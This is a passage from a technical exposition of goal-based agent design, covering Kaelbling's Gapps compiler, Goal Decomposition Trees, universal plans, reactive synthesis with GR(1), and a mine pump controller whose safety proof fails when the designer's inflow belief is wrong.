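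A program is a set of condition-action pairs. The conditions test the output of the perception component. The program has no memory, so the perception component must store anything the agent has to remember.

### When an action leads to a goal

Informally, an action leads to a goal if it is a correct step towards it. Kaelbling makes this more precise for the three basic kinds of goal:

- The action a leads to do(a).
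- An action leads to ach(p) if it is consistent with p being true eventually.
- An action leads to maint(p) if, whenever p is true now, the action implies that p is still true at the next moment.

For compound goals, with a ⇝ G for "a leads to G", she requires that:

- if a ⇝ G and a ⇝ G′, then a ⇝ (G and G′);
- if a ⇝ G or a ⇝ G′, then a ⇝ (G or G′);
- if p is true and a ⇝ G, or p is false and a ⇝ G′, then a ⇝ (if p then G, else G′).

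Kaelbling and Rosenschein later added that if a leads to G, and G implies G′, then a leads to G′.

These definitions are lenient. Sitting still for a minute leads to "the robot is in room 12", as long as the robot can still get there afterwards. Once p is false, every action leads to maint(p), so if the pump is already running in critical methane, leaving it on counts as leading to the goal of never running it there.

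A program *weakly satisfies* a goal if, whenever one of its conditions is true, the corresponding action leads to the goal. The program's *domain* is the set of situations in which at least one condition is true. A program *strongly satisfies* a goal if it weakly satisfies the goal and its domain contains every situation. Even a program with no condition-action pairs weakly satisfies every goal, because it never specifies an action.

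### How the compiler evaluates a goal

The compiler breaks the top-level goal down until only actions are left, and builds the program on the way back up. What it does depends on the form of the goal:

- *Do.* It creates a single pair whose condition is always true. The action has one field filled in and the others blank.
- *And.* It merges every pair of the first program with every pair of the second. The merged condition requires both original conditions and also that the two actions agree. They agree if, in every field, their values are equal or at least one is blank. The merged action takes whichever value is filled in.
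- *Or.* It puts the pairs of both programs into one set.
- *If.* It adds the test to every condition of the first program and the test's negation to every condition of the second, and then proceeds as for "or".
- *Not.* It moves the negation inwards. "Not (G and G′)" becomes "not G, or not G′", and "not ach(p)" becomes "maint(not p)". This continues until "not" applies only to a condition p, for which the programmer must supply a rule, or to an action.
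- *Ach* and *maint.* It finds every rule that matches the goal, evaluates the right-hand side of each, and combines the results as for "or".

The compiler handles a negated action poorly. "Don't drive at speed 6" should permit every other speed, but the compiler can't list them, so it returns the empty program.

### A conjunction worked by hand

The pump's two conflicting goals show what "and" does. Let the action have two fields, the pump command and the alarm command, and let "–" stand for a blank. Suppose the rules for keeping the mine dry give this program:

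- high water: (on, –)
- low water: (off, –)

The rules for the methane goal give another:

- methane: (off, –)
- no methane: (–, –)

The last pair permits any action. Two programs of two pairs produce four merged pairs:

| From the dry-mine program | From the methane program | Merged condition | Merged action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High water: pump on | Methane: pump off | High water, methane, and "on" equals "off" | None |
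| High water: pump on | No methane: anything | High water, no methane | (on, –) |
| Low water: pump off | Methane: pump off | Low water, methane | (off, –) |
| Low water: pump off | No methane: anything | Low water, no methane | (off, –) |

The first merged pair drops out because "on" never equals "off". The other three cover every situation except high water with methane, which is the boundary condition of the two goals. So the merge has located the conflict, but the compiler doesn't report it and only leaves that situation out of the program's domain.

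Here both values are constants. Often a field contains an expression, such as a wheel speed that depends on the distance left to travel, and the compiler can't tell whether two expressions will have equal values. It then adds an equality test to the merged condition, and the circuit performs the test at run time.

### From pairs to a circuit

The finished circuit tests the conditions in a fixed order and outputs the action paired with the first true condition. The compiler may choose any order, since every action whose condition is true leads to the goal. If the chosen action leaves some values unspecified, the compiler fills them in arbitrarily.

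If no condition is true, the circuit outputs an error action to alert the programmer to the mistake. In the mine, this would happen when the water was high and methane was present, which is a dangerous time to discover a mistake. The designer would do better to look for situations that no condition covers before installing the controller. Two input signals give only four combinations to check. For larger programs, a SAT solver could search for an uncovered situation, provided that the conditions are ordinary logical formulas.

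The number of pairs is a more serious difficulty. Joining goals with "or" adds their numbers of pairs, while joining them with "and" multiplies them. Ten goals with four pairs each give 40 pairs when joined with "or", but up to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 when joined with "and". Clashing actions and contradictory conditions eliminate some merged pairs, but not necessarily enough.

Kaelbling mentions an equivalent circuit whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs. For a million pairs, the depth would be about 20 levels, so the circuit could still respond quickly, but it would have to contain all the conditions. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990) write in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, a report to the US Air Force, that caching made the compiler significantly faster. Caching by itself wouldn't make the program smaller. Kaelbling found Gapps very useful for writing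 navigation programs for a mobile robot at SRI International, but she doesn't give the size of those programs.

### The hammer and the saw

Merging can also fail when the goals are compatible. Suppose a robot has to get a hammer and a saw that are in different rooms. Each goal's program drives the robot towards a different tool, so the wheel speeds conflict and no merged pair remains. The merged program then gives the robot no action, although it could fetch one tool and then the other.

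Kaelbling's solution is to let the programmer write a rule for the two goals together:

1. If the robot has the hammer, it keeps the hammer and gets the saw.
2. If it has the saw, it keeps the saw and gets the hammer.
3. If it has neither, it goes for the closer one.

The program has no memory, so the robot chooses between the tools again on every tick. If the path to each tool is clear, the choice is stable, because the tool the robot moves towards remains the closer one.

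She also gives a general version for any two goals, with a test for which is better to pursue first. This version assumes that the robot can achieve one goal and keep it while achieving the other. The three-block problem described earlier violates this assumption, so whichever goal comes first, the program soon has no action that serves both.

### Dropping the least important goal

A programmer can also give the agent a prioritized list of goals. The agent follows the program for the first goal that has an applicable action. For example, a robot could follow a planned route to a room if possible and otherwise find its way with local navigation. The programmer doesn't have to specify in advance when the planned route will fail.

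A *prioritized conjunction* of G₁, G₂ and G₃ has the agent pursue all three goals if it can, otherwise G₁ and G₂, and otherwise G₁ alone. Kaelbling's example is a robot that can push blocks and talk. Its goals, in order of priority, are to avoid crashing, to get a block into room 3, and to avoid bothering humans. As long as it can push the block, it meets all three. If the block is in a corner, the robot can't get behind it because a wall is in the way. No action then serves all three goals, so the robot drops the last one and asks somebody to move the block. Once the block is out of the corner, the robot goes back to pushing. The compiler works out both changes in behaviour beforehand from the order of the goals, so the programmer doesn't have to write rules for them.

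For the mine, a prioritized conjunction fills the gap at high water with methane, but the order of the goals needs care. The alarm requires one bit of memory, which the perception component can keep. Call this bit "danger", and suppose that it is on exactly when the rule derived by hand requires the alarm. The alarm program is then:

- danger: (–, on)
- no danger: (–, off)

Suppose the designer ranks the methane goal first, the dry mine second and the alarm third. When the water is high and methane is present, the three programs have no common action. Dropping the alarm goal doesn't help, because the other two still clash. That leaves only the methane goal, whose action is (off, –). The compiler fills the blank with an arbitrary value, so the alarm may stay silent while the mine floods. A prioritized conjunction drops goals only from the end, so it never tries the first and third goals together.

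If the designer ranks the alarm above the dry mine, only the dry mine has to be given up, and the action is (off, on). In every other situation all three programs agree, so the compiled program behaves exactly like the two rules the designer derived by hand.

Sometimes a compromise between two actions is better than choosing one of them, so Kaelbling lets the programmer define how to merge values that differ. Suppose a robot has to reach a destination without crashing. One program might give a velocity towards the destination and another a velocity away from the nearest obstacle, and the robot would take the average. But an average may lead to neither goal. If the two velocities are equal and opposite, the robot stops. Kaelbling suggests a safer version that merges velocities only if they lie in the same half-plane. The pump can't compromise in this way because it can only be on or off.

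### What the correctness result covers

Kaelbling states that the basic evaluation procedure is correct, meaning that the program it produces for a goal weakly satisfies that goal. Neither of the two Gapps papers includes the proof, but the definitions suggest how it goes. A merged action fits both original actions, so it leads to both goals and therefore to their conjunction. In a program for "G or G′", each action leads to at least one of the two goals, which is enough. If a pair comes from a reduction rule, its action leads to G′, and by the meaning of the rule it also leads to G.

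That last step depends on the rule being true, which the compiler doesn't check. If the programmer writes a rule that reduces "the mine is empty" to "switch the alarm on", the compiler accepts it whether or not the miners can hear the alarm. The rules contain parts of K, the designer's beliefs, but don't state them separately for an expert to check.

The result also leaves open whether the agent ever reaches its goal. Suppose the hammer-and-saw rule mistakenly sends the robot to the tool that is further away. A robot that starts nearer the hammer heads for the saw, but just past the halfway point the hammer becomes the further tool, so the robot turns round. It keeps turning back like this for ever and never gets either tool. Yet every step leads to the goal, because every step is consistent with the robot eventually having both tools. The program also has an action for every situation, and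 it strongly satisfies the goal.

Conjunctions make the definition weaker still. If a corridor ends in two one-way doors, one to the hammer and one to the saw, driving down it is consistent with getting the hammer and also with getting the saw. By the rule for "and", driving down the corridor therefore leads to getting both, even though getting both is impossible.

Kaelbling acknowledges that the definition may seem too weak, and would have preferred to require that an action make actual progress. She accepts the weaker condition because she sees no good way to define progress for all domains. Distance fails as a measure, for example, because a robot that has to go round a wall gets further from its destination before it gets closer. The compiler works with any definition of "leads to" that has the required properties, so a programmer can adopt a stricter one for a particular task. She also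 considers gaps in the domain unavoidable in general, because there can't be a suitable action for every situation.

Deadlines are one remedy for the lack of progress. Kaelbling and Rosenschein use goals of the form "achieve p before q", which they consider the usual case because an agent rarely wants something no matter how long it takes. In their three-block example, the tower must be built within two moves. At time 0, the program allows the arm to take A off a finished tower, because there is still time to put it back. At time 1, the program only allows the arm to put A on B, and only if B is already on C.

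An arm with this program can't waste time indefinitely. But if C starts on top of A, the tower needs three moves, and the program specifies no action. A deadline therefore replaces endless delay with situations where the program has no action, which the designer can look for in advance. Using a deadline also requires correct beliefs about what each move does, because the compiler works backwards from the goal to find which moves leave enough time.

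According to *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, a page in a 1994 online survey of agent research, the theoretical limits of the approach were still not well understood.

### Proving each step

Goal Decomposition Trees require the designer to prove the steps that Gapps accepts without proof. *Agent Design with Goal Decomposition Trees* (Mermet, Simon and Zanuttini, 2008) describes every node of the tree as a goal with a satisfaction condition. The condition can compare variables' values before and after the agent pursues the goal. For instance, x′ = x + 1 means that x has increased by one. Most leaves have an action with a precondition and a postcondition. If the action can fail, the designer also states what is true after a failure.

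Each of the other nodes has one of eight operators, which determines how the agent uses the subgoals. *SeqAnd* takes two subgoals in order, *SeqOr* tries the second if the first fails, *Case* chooses according to a condition, and *Iter* repeats one subgoal until the parent goal holds. The remaining four are versions of "and" and "or" that leave the order open or prevent other agents from changing certain variables between the two subgoals.

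Each operator comes with proof obligations, which are formulas the designer has to prove. Suppose the parent goal is x′ = 2x + 2, and the agent first increases x by one and then doubles it. With x* for the value in between, the obligation for *SeqAnd* is

(x* = x + 1 ∧ x′ = 2x*) → x′ = 2x + 2

which is true because 2(x + 1) = 2x + 2. The proof relies on x being internal to the agent, so that nothing else can change it between the two subgoals. If x were the water level in a mine, the water might rise in the meantime. For such variables, the method doesn't let the designer assume that the result of the first subgoal still holds when the second begins.

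For *Iter*, the designer has to find a *variant*, a quantity that can't decrease forever, such as the number of steps to a destination. The designer must then prove that every repetition reduces the variant, even if the subgoal fails that time, and that the parent goal holds once the variant reaches its minimum.

The robot that wavers between the hammer and the saw would fail this test. It keeps returning to the same positions, so no quantity that depends only on its position can keep decreasing. The designer could use a counter that goes down at every step, but couldn't prove that the robot would have a tool when the counter reaches zero.

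The designer has to invent the variant, and Mermet and colleagues require it to be an internal variable, so that only the agent affects it. The natural variant for the pump is the amount of water, but that belongs to the environment. The designer would have to use a count of the minutes left instead. By the earlier figures, a running pump needs at most 4 minutes to get the water below the mark if there is no methane. The designer would also have to show from the beliefs about the inflow that the water is below the mark when the count reaches zero.

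The proof obligations at a node concern only that node and its children, so a designer who changes one part of the tree doesn't have to repeat the whole proof. A program can also translate the tree into an automaton that carries out the behaviour. Mermet and colleagues prove that the automaton does what the tree specifies, whether or not the designer has proved that the tree achieves its goal. So a designer who can't prove an obligation can still generate the automaton and test it with a model checker.

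The two methods also produce different behaviour. A Gapps agent retests its conditions on every tick and can pursue several goals with one combined action. An agent with a decomposition tree pursues its subgoals one at a time, even when the operator is "and", and may not notice that it has already achieved the parent goal. In one of Mermet and colleagues' examples, an agent that has to reach the second-to-last square in a row passes over it, goes on to the end and then steps back.

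### Two robots on Mars

*Specifying, Verifying and Implementing a MAS* (Mermet, Simon and colleagues, 2007) tries the method on two robots that clear garbage from a grid representing the surface of Mars. The first robot searches the grid. It picks up each piece of garbage it finds, carries it to the second robot, drops it there and returns to where it found it. The second robot stays in place and burns what it receives. Other researchers had already programmed these robots in AgentSpeak, an agent programming language, and checked the programs with a model checker.

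The first robot's arm can fail to pick up a piece, but it needs at most three attempts. The tree handles these retries with *Iter*, whose variant is three minus the number of failed attempts. The proof relies on the limit of three attempts given in the description of the arm, so it would not apply to a real arm that could need more.

The first robot also has to wait until the second robot's cell is empty before it drops anything, and it can't empty the cell itself. In the tree this is an *external goal*, which the designer links to a goal of the second robot. The designer must then prove that the second robot always achieves the linked goal, that achieving it leaves the cell empty, and that the second robot will eventually pursue it whenever the first is waiting.

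The resulting proof covers grids of any size with any number of pieces, whereas the model checker had covered a 5 × 5 grid with two pieces. However, an automatic prover may fail to prove true obligations in first-order logic, while a model checker runs without help on a finite grid. Mermet and colleagues had not yet connected their tools to a theorem prover when they published the case study.

The first robot's tree has 30 nodes, compared with nine plans in AgentSpeak. Much of the difference comes from details that the AgentSpeak version leaves out, such as how the robot moves to the next cell. Without these details, the tree has 13 nodes.

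A failed proof exposed a mistake in the design. An early version didn't guarantee that the second robot was free when it had to pick up a new piece, so the robot might still have been holding the previous one. The designers added the missing precondition. They then also had to change the robot's initial state, because otherwise the proof that it starts in a permitted state would have failed.

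## Computing the behaviour directly from a goal and a model of the environment

A designer can give a program the goal and a model of what each action does, and the program works out what the agent should do in every situation. The designer then doesn't have to invent subgoals, as they would when writing goal-reduction rules for Gapps or a Goal Decomposition Tree. But the model has to be accurate, and the computation can become very large.

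### Plans without a starting point

A classical planner takes one initial situation and one goal and returns a sequence of actions. If something unexpected happens halfway through, the rest of the sequence may be useless. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed a planner that receives only a goal condition and descriptions of the actions, without an initial situation. Because the agent's starting point and later events are unknown, the planner has to specify a reaction for every anticipated situation, including sabotage. Schoppers called the result a universal plan. The environment's behaviour determines which part of the plan the agent carries out.

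Kaelbling and Rosenschein show that Gapps can compute such a plan from a single general rule. The rule is for goals of the form "achieve p before q":

1. If q is true, the agent has failed.
2. If p is true, the agent may do anything.
3. If some action a would make p true at the next moment, the agent does a. This is the case when regress(a, p), the condition under which a brings about p, is true.
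4. Otherwise, for some action a, the agent achieves regress(a, p) before regress(a, q).

Step 4 produces another goal of the same form, so the rule applies to its own output. Without a limit on how far back it may go, the compiler would never stop.

In the three-block example, p is "A is on B and B is on C", and q is "it is time 2". The clock starts at 0 and each move takes one tick. The last move has to put A on B, which requires B to be on C already, with nothing on A or B. This gives the first pair in the table below. Regressing the deadline through the same move turns "time 2" into "time 1", so the new goal is to have B on C, with nothing on A or B, before time 1. The four ways to do that in one move give the other four pairs. In the table, "clear" means that nothing is on top.

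| Time | Situation | Move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | B is on C, and A and B are clear | A onto B |
| 0 | B is on C, and A and B are clear | A onto the table |
| 0 | A is on B, B is on C, and A is clear | A onto the table |
| 0 | A, B and C are all clear | B onto C |
| 0 | B is on A, and B and C are clear | B onto C |

The second move achieves nothing, since A is already on the table, but the program allows it because at time 0 there is a tick to spare. Kaelbling and Rosenschein regard allowing such moves as an advantage. The more moves a program allows, the more likely some are to remain when the compiler merges it with the program for another goal.

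Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements. At time 0 the program has a move for four of them, the finished tower and the three others from which the arm can build it within two moves. At time 1 it has a move for only one. Every arrangement is at most four moves from the tower, so with a deadline at time 4 the program would have a move for all 13 at time 0. The list also has no pair for a finished tower at time 1, although step 2 of the rule lets the arm do anything then.

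### How many gates a plan needs

Thirteen arrangements are easy to go through, but Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* (1989) that most universal plans are far too large to build. He defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that the agent can perform immediately, and based his objection on a count of the possible plans.

Suppose the agent has *n* yes-or-no sensors, every combination of readings can occur, and the readings are enough to determine the right action. There are then 2ⁿ situations. If the agent has *a* one-bit outputs, a plan picks one of 2ᵃ output combinations for each situation, so there are (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ) plans.

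Suppose the plan is implemented as a circuit of g two-input gates. There are 16 types of gate, and each of the 2g gate inputs and a outputs can come from any of the g gates or n sensors. So there are at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a) such circuits. g has to be on the order of 2ⁿ for there to be as many circuits as plans.

The pump controller has two inputs and two outputs, so there are only 4⁴ = 256 plans, and each needs only a few gates. Thirty inputs give 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 situations. By Ginsberg's formula, most plans with 30 inputs and a single output need at least about 20 million gates, and most with 40 inputs and a single output need at least about 15 billion.

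An approximate plan doesn't help much. The count above already assumes a circuit with one output, so it also applies to a circuit that only determines whether the agent acts at all.

Ginsberg also doubted that the plans people want are unusually simple. Schoppers had imagined a baby that wanders about and moves the blocks. If the baby moves the first block each time the agent goes to fetch the second, a person in the agent's place might carry both at once, fetch them in the other order, or lock the baby in the bathroom. The best choice depends on many details, such as whose baby it is, and a universal plan would have to cover all of them in advance. Ginsberg didn't object to preparing for likely contingencies, but he concluded that an agent also needs to be able to reason when something else happens.

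### The replies

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, answered that the count concerns arbitrary functions and isn't specific to action. The same argument would show that vision is impossible, because most functions of a million pixels need an absurdly large circuit. But the functions people want to compute have structure. Many inputs can't occur, and most of the others fall into a few classes, each calling for a single response.

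Chapman's demonstration used Ginsberg's own example of stacking nine blocks so that their labels spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack it sees, and ran it with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. The circuit that decides what to do has 152 gates.

Blockhead keeps track of a few places in the scene with visual markers. It moves one marker to the bottom of the stack it has to copy and looks for another block with the same label. It moves any blocks on top of that block to the table, one at a time. It then adds the block to the copy, moves the first marker up by one and starts again. Because Blockhead clears every heap of junk in the same way, it never has to distinguish between them. The markers also serve as memory, which Ginsberg's universal plans don't have.

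The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which finds a block with a given label on request. Ginsberg had already pointed out that clever enough sensors make any plan small, since a sensor could report "take action 1 now". Blockhead's visual operations are much less specific than that, and Chapman argues that nearly all of them would be useful for other tasks too. However, he worked out the routine himself. So Blockhead is good evidence that a compact behaviour can exist for a task with a vast number of situations, but not that a program could have computed it from the goal.

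Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, defends universal plans as stores of reactions for classes of situations, which take up memory but shorten the average time needed to choose a response. Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, calculates that N blocks have roughly Nᴺ situations, but that his universal plans grow only as N³. Going from 9 blocks to 18 multiplies N³ by 8 and Nᴺ by about 100 trillion. He attributes the difference to variables, which let one rule, such as "if something is on the block you need, move it", apply to every block, whereas a circuit of yes-or-no inputs needs a separate part for each.

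In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that store the results of earlier planning for some situations. He thought that Chapman and Schoppers also accepted this distinction.

### A limit on small, fast plans

The count and the examples don't settle which tasks have small plans. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Backstrom prove that some simple-looking tasks almost certainly have no universal plan that is small, fast and able to reach the goal from every situation from which it is reachable. A plan is small if its size grows only polynomially with the description of the problem, and fast if its running time does.

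Their proof turns 3SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a planning task. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be true. The agent can set each of n variables once, to true or false, and can then tick off any clause that has become true. The goal is to have every possible clause ticked. For a particular formula, the clauses that aren't in it are already ticked at the start. Only this starting situation differs between formulas with n variables, while the actions and the goal stay the same.

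A single universal plan for this goal would therefore solve all 3SAT problems with n variables. If the plan were both small and fast, much of the polynomial hierarchy, a standard classification of hard problems, would collapse, which complexity theorists widely believe doesn't happen. The proof applies to any way of storing the plan, including Schoppers's use of variables.

The task is trivial if either speed or small size is not required. A decision tree with an entry for every situation is fast but may be exponentially large. A planner that starts afresh at each step and returns only the first action is small but may be slow. Such a planner must also find shortest plans, or it may loop. In an example from Jonsson and Backstrom, the planner's first plan is to switch q off and then achieve p. Once q is off, its new plan is to switch q on and then achieve p, so the agent switches q on and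 off forever.

They also report a result by Bart Selman that helps explain why the blocks gave such different impressions. Even for blocks, small universal plans that always take the fewest moves would cause the same collapse. Blockhead dumps the junk on the table without minimizing moves. Whether a small plan is feasible therefore depends largely on whether the designer wants just the tower or wants it in as few moves as possible.

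### Synthesis as a game

A universal plan maps the current situation alone to an action, and its goal is usually a condition to reach. Reactive synthesis handles any goal written as a temporal logic formula and constructs a behaviour that, like the function f, may depend on the whole history. It treats the problem as a game with infinitely many rounds. In each round, the environment chooses the inputs and then the agent chooses the outputs. The agent wins if the resulting sequence of inputs and outputs satisfies the formula, and a strategy that wins against every possible environment is a correct f.

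Earlier methods checked only whether some sequence satisfies the formula, which assumes that the environment will cooperate. The pump's original flood and methane goals pass that check. In the game, however, the environment can send high water and methane in the same round, and the agent loses because it cannot meet both goals.

Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs*, distinguishes two reasons why a specification may be impossible for any agent to meet. It may contradict itself, or it may require the agent to know the future. "The pump is on now exactly when the water will be high at the next reading" is consistent, but the environment can always make it false, because the next water level can depend on what the agent has just chosen.

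In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner gave an algorithm for specifications written in linear temporal logic, the logic with □ and ◊ used so far. If any agent can meet the specification, the algorithm constructs one. Its worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of the specification, and no algorithm can avoid this.

The two exponentials come from two stages. The algorithm first translates the formula into an automaton that accepts an infinite sequence if the formula is true of it. This automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and it is nondeterministic, so it may guess how the sequence will continue. An agent in the middle of a game can't rely on such guesses, because the environment's later moves aren't fixed yet. The algorithm therefore has to convert the automaton into one whose state depends only on the past, which can cause a second exponential increase.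 For scale, 2^(2^10) has 309 digits.

### GR(1)

Many practical specifications don't need the full logic. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) designs*, describe a class of games called General Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). The agent's winning condition has the form

(□◊p₁ ∧ … ∧ □◊pₘ) → (□◊q₁ ∧ … ∧ □◊qₙ)

The formula □◊p means that p is true infinitely often. Each p and q is a condition on the current state and contains no temporal operators. The p's are assumptions about the environment and the q's are guarantees by the agent, the same division as between K and R. The rules of the game contain the remaining beliefs, such as how the water responds to the pump.

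The number of symbolic steps is quadratic in the number of states, and each step can handle a whole set of states at once. This is far better than doubly exponential, but the number of states still doubles with every yes-or-no signal, so four signals give 16 states and 30 give over a billion.

Quantities are awkward too, because the designer has to divide them into a few levels. Maderbacher, Windisch and Bloem extend the method to integers and real numbers in *Synthesis from Infinite-State Generalized Reactivity(1) Specifications*, using an SMT solver, which checks logical formulas containing arithmetic. A designer could then describe the water in the mine by its volume.

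### A game with three water levels

Here is a GR(1) game small enough to solve by hand. The controller can distinguish three water levels: 0 (below the mark), 1 and 2. In each round the environment first decides whether there is methane. If there is, the pump must stay off. Running the pump lowers the water by one level. When the pump is off, the environment may raise it by one level, to a maximum of 2.

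The agent has to satisfy

(□◊ no methane) → (□◊ level 0)

In words, if the mine is free of methane infinitely often, the water must be below the mark infinitely often. Degiovanni and colleagues used nearly the same goal to test their program. The table gives the result of each round if the agent pumps whenever it may and the environment does its worst:

| Level now | Methane | Pump | Next level |
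| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No | On | 0 |
| 0 | Yes | Off | 1 |
| 1 | No | On | 0 |
| 1 | Yes | Off | 2 |
| 2 | No | On | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | Off | 2 |

The solution works backwards from level 0.

1. From level 1, the agent reaches level 0 in one round if there is no methane.
2. From level 2, it needs two rounds without methane, one after the other.
3. The environment can prevent this. It sends no methane when the water is at level 2, and methane when the water is at level 1.
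4. The water then goes back and forth between 2 and 1. Every other round is free of methane, so the assumption is true, but the water never gets to level 0.
5. If the game starts at level 0, the environment sends methane, raises the water to level 1 and continues in the same way.

So the agent loses from every level. The agent in the table already pumps whenever the rules permit, and leaving the pump off in a round without methane would only make things worse. The game shows that the goal's assumption is too weak, although the goal looked reasonable at first.

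A stronger assumption is that, infinitely often, two rounds in a row are free of methane. GR(1) allows only conditions on the current state after □◊, so the designer adds one bit that records whether the previous round was free of methane. Now the agent wins from every level by pumping whenever the water is above level 0 and there is no methane. Two such rounds in a row bring the water down to level 0 from wherever it was. If they stop coming, the assumption is false and the agent has no further obligation. (Some agents can win by making an assumption false themselves, but in this model the controller has no influence on the methane.)

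The designer has to ask mining experts whether the mine really has such pauses in the methane. If it doesn't, the strategy is useless, and the designer has to go back to the alarm.

### The agent design problem

In 2000, Wooldridge asked more generally whether, given a description of an environment and a task, there is an agent guaranteed to carry out the task in that environment. He called this the agent design problem and studied it for achievement and maintenance tasks.

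He proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete for both kinds of task in the most general case he considered. It is therefore among the hardest problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. All known methods for such problems can take exponential time.

Later results show how much depends on the limits placed on the agent and its environment:

- If the agent may take any number of actions, no algorithm solves the problem. For achievement tasks, a program can search until it finds a suitable agent, but will search for ever if there isn't one. For maintenance tasks, even finding a suitable agent whenever one exists is beyond any program.
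- If the agent has to succeed within a given number of actions, the problem is PSPACE-complete or NP-complete, depending on the details.
- If runs are bounded and the environment's response depends only on its present state and the agent's action, there are polynomial-time algorithms. The problem is NL-complete if each action has one possible result and P-complete if it may have several.

Iain Stewart completely classified the complexity of the bounded cases by the number of environment states and the number of agent actions. Apart from trivial cases, each is P-complete, NP-complete, co-NP-complete or PSPACE-complete. If the runs can be longer but are still bounded, each class becomes its exponential counterpart.

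The mine is one of the easy cases if its state includes the amount of water, the methane, the pump's condition and the miners' locations. However, "polynomial" means polynomial in the size of the environment's description, and a list of all those states could be very long. Searching only for agents that react to the current state is easier than the general problem, but still intractable in general. In the mine, this search would also miss the alarm rule, which needs one bit of memory.

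### What decomposition still contributes

Splitting a goal makes the games smaller. Sixteen yes-or-no signals give 65,536 states, and the square of that is about 4.3 billion. Two games with eight signals each have 256 states each, and the two squares add up to 131,072. A designer can separate the games if they are independent, or if one part's guarantee can serve as the other's assumption. Finding such a condition is the same work as finding a milestone. In the mine, "the pump runs within 1 minute of a command" is a guarantee by the pump and an assumption for the controller.

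A decomposition also remains usable when the system changes. If the company buys a faster pump, the designer revises *Response* and the deadlines that depend on it, but doesn't have to change the alarm. A program that instead solves one large game has to solve it again, and the new controller may have little in common with the old one.

A synthesized controller is correct for its formula, but it may be a table of thousands of states with nothing linking a particular row to a particular goal, so an engineer can't look up why the alarm stays on at a certain point. If the controller has no winning strategy, the algorithm can supply the environment's winning strategy, as in the game above, but somebody still has to choose among the alternatives in the goal graph, such as enlarging the pit, buying another pump or giving up a goal.

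The two approaches can also be combined. In agent planning programs, the designer writes the outline as a finite-state program. Each instruction has a condition for starting, a goal to achieve and a condition to maintain meanwhile. An algorithm then finds plans that carry out every instruction and always leave the agent able to continue with whichever instruction comes next. Finding these plans is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. Most designers would probably prefer this division of labour, since they still write the part they will have to explain to others.

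### From sentences to formulas

Two of the main obstacles to using synthesis in practice are the amount of computation it requires and the difficulty of writing temporal logic. Language models can draft formulas from ordinary sentences, but synthesis reveals only some of the mistakes in those formulas.

Suppose a designer asks for a translation of "If there is methane while the water is high, the alarm sounds until the water is low." Let h stand for high water, m for methane and a for the alarm. Here are three drafts a model might plausibly produce:

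| Formula | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| □(h ∧ m → (a W ¬h)) | The alarm sounds until the water is low, however long that takes |
| □(h ∧ m → (a U ¬h)) | The same, and the water must become low at some point |
| □(h ∧ m → a) | The alarm sounds while there is methane and high water |

The second formula uses U, the strict form of "until", which requires the awaited condition to occur eventually. If the methane never clears, no controller can meet this requirement, so a synthesizer would reject the formula and the designer would notice. A synthesizer would accept the third formula, which is easy to satisfy, and could return a controller that stops the alarm as soon as the methane clears even if the water is still high, which *Keep sounding* forbids.

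A designer who doesn't read temporal logic can still choose between the first formula and the third. A program can search for a run that satisfies one but not the other. Here it would find a run in which the water is high, methane appears and then clears, and the alarm then stops. The designer only has to say whether that run is acceptable.

The same search is a fairer way to score translations than comparing symbols, because □(m → ¬p) and □(p → ¬m) look different but mean the same. Errors in single sentences add up over a whole specification. A model that translated 95 per cent of sentences correctly, with independent errors, would get all the sentences in a set of 20 right only about 36 per cent of the time.

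## When the designer's beliefs are wrong

The pump controller's specification depends on the belief that at most 10 cubic metres of water enter the mine each minute. Suppose that after a wet winter the true figure is 20. The methane stays low, and the controller and the pump each take the full minute the designer allowed.

1. The water reaches the mark, and 2 minutes later the pump starts. By then 40 cubic metres have entered.
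2. From then on 20 cubic metres enter each minute and the pump removes 15, so the volume rises by 5 a minute.
3. The remaining 200 cubic metres of room fill up in 40 minutes. The mine floods 42 minutes after the water reached the mark.

The alarm doesn't sound, because its rule requires a methane signal and there isn't one. The miners may still be at work when the mine floods. A controller that reacts within 20 seconds would delay the flood by only about 2 minutes.

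The controller has met its specification at every reading, and the proof of the goal is still valid. The goal fails because one of the proof's premises, the belief about the inflow, is false.

The designer used the inflow figure to show two things. The first is that a running pump lowers the water, which stops being true when the inflow exceeds 15. The second is that the miners have 24 minutes to leave if methane keeps the pump off. They need up to 21 minutes and 40 seconds, so this second argument already fails at an inflow of about 11.

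An inflow of 12 would therefore be hard to notice. The pump copes with it, and the mine may seem safe for years. When high water and methane do coincide, the mine floods after 20 minutes, when the last miner may still need more than a minute and a half to get out. The evacuation was supposed to protect the miners when the pump couldn't, but both depend on the same belief. The designer could have discovered this by asking how wrong each belief could be before some step of the proof fails.

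### Four kinds of false belief

False beliefs differ in how they come about and in whether the controller's inputs give any sign of them.

| Kind of error | Example in the mine | What the controller's inputs show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A wrong fact of nature | More than 15 cubic metres of water enter each minute | The water stays high although the pump command is on |
| A wrong expectation of a person or machine | A visitor doesn't know what the alarm means and stays in the mine | Nothing unusual |
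| A wrong model of a sensor or action | The water sensor is stuck at "low" | A dry mine |
| A missing possibility | Running the pump draws methane out of the rock | The methane signal comes on soon after the pump starts |

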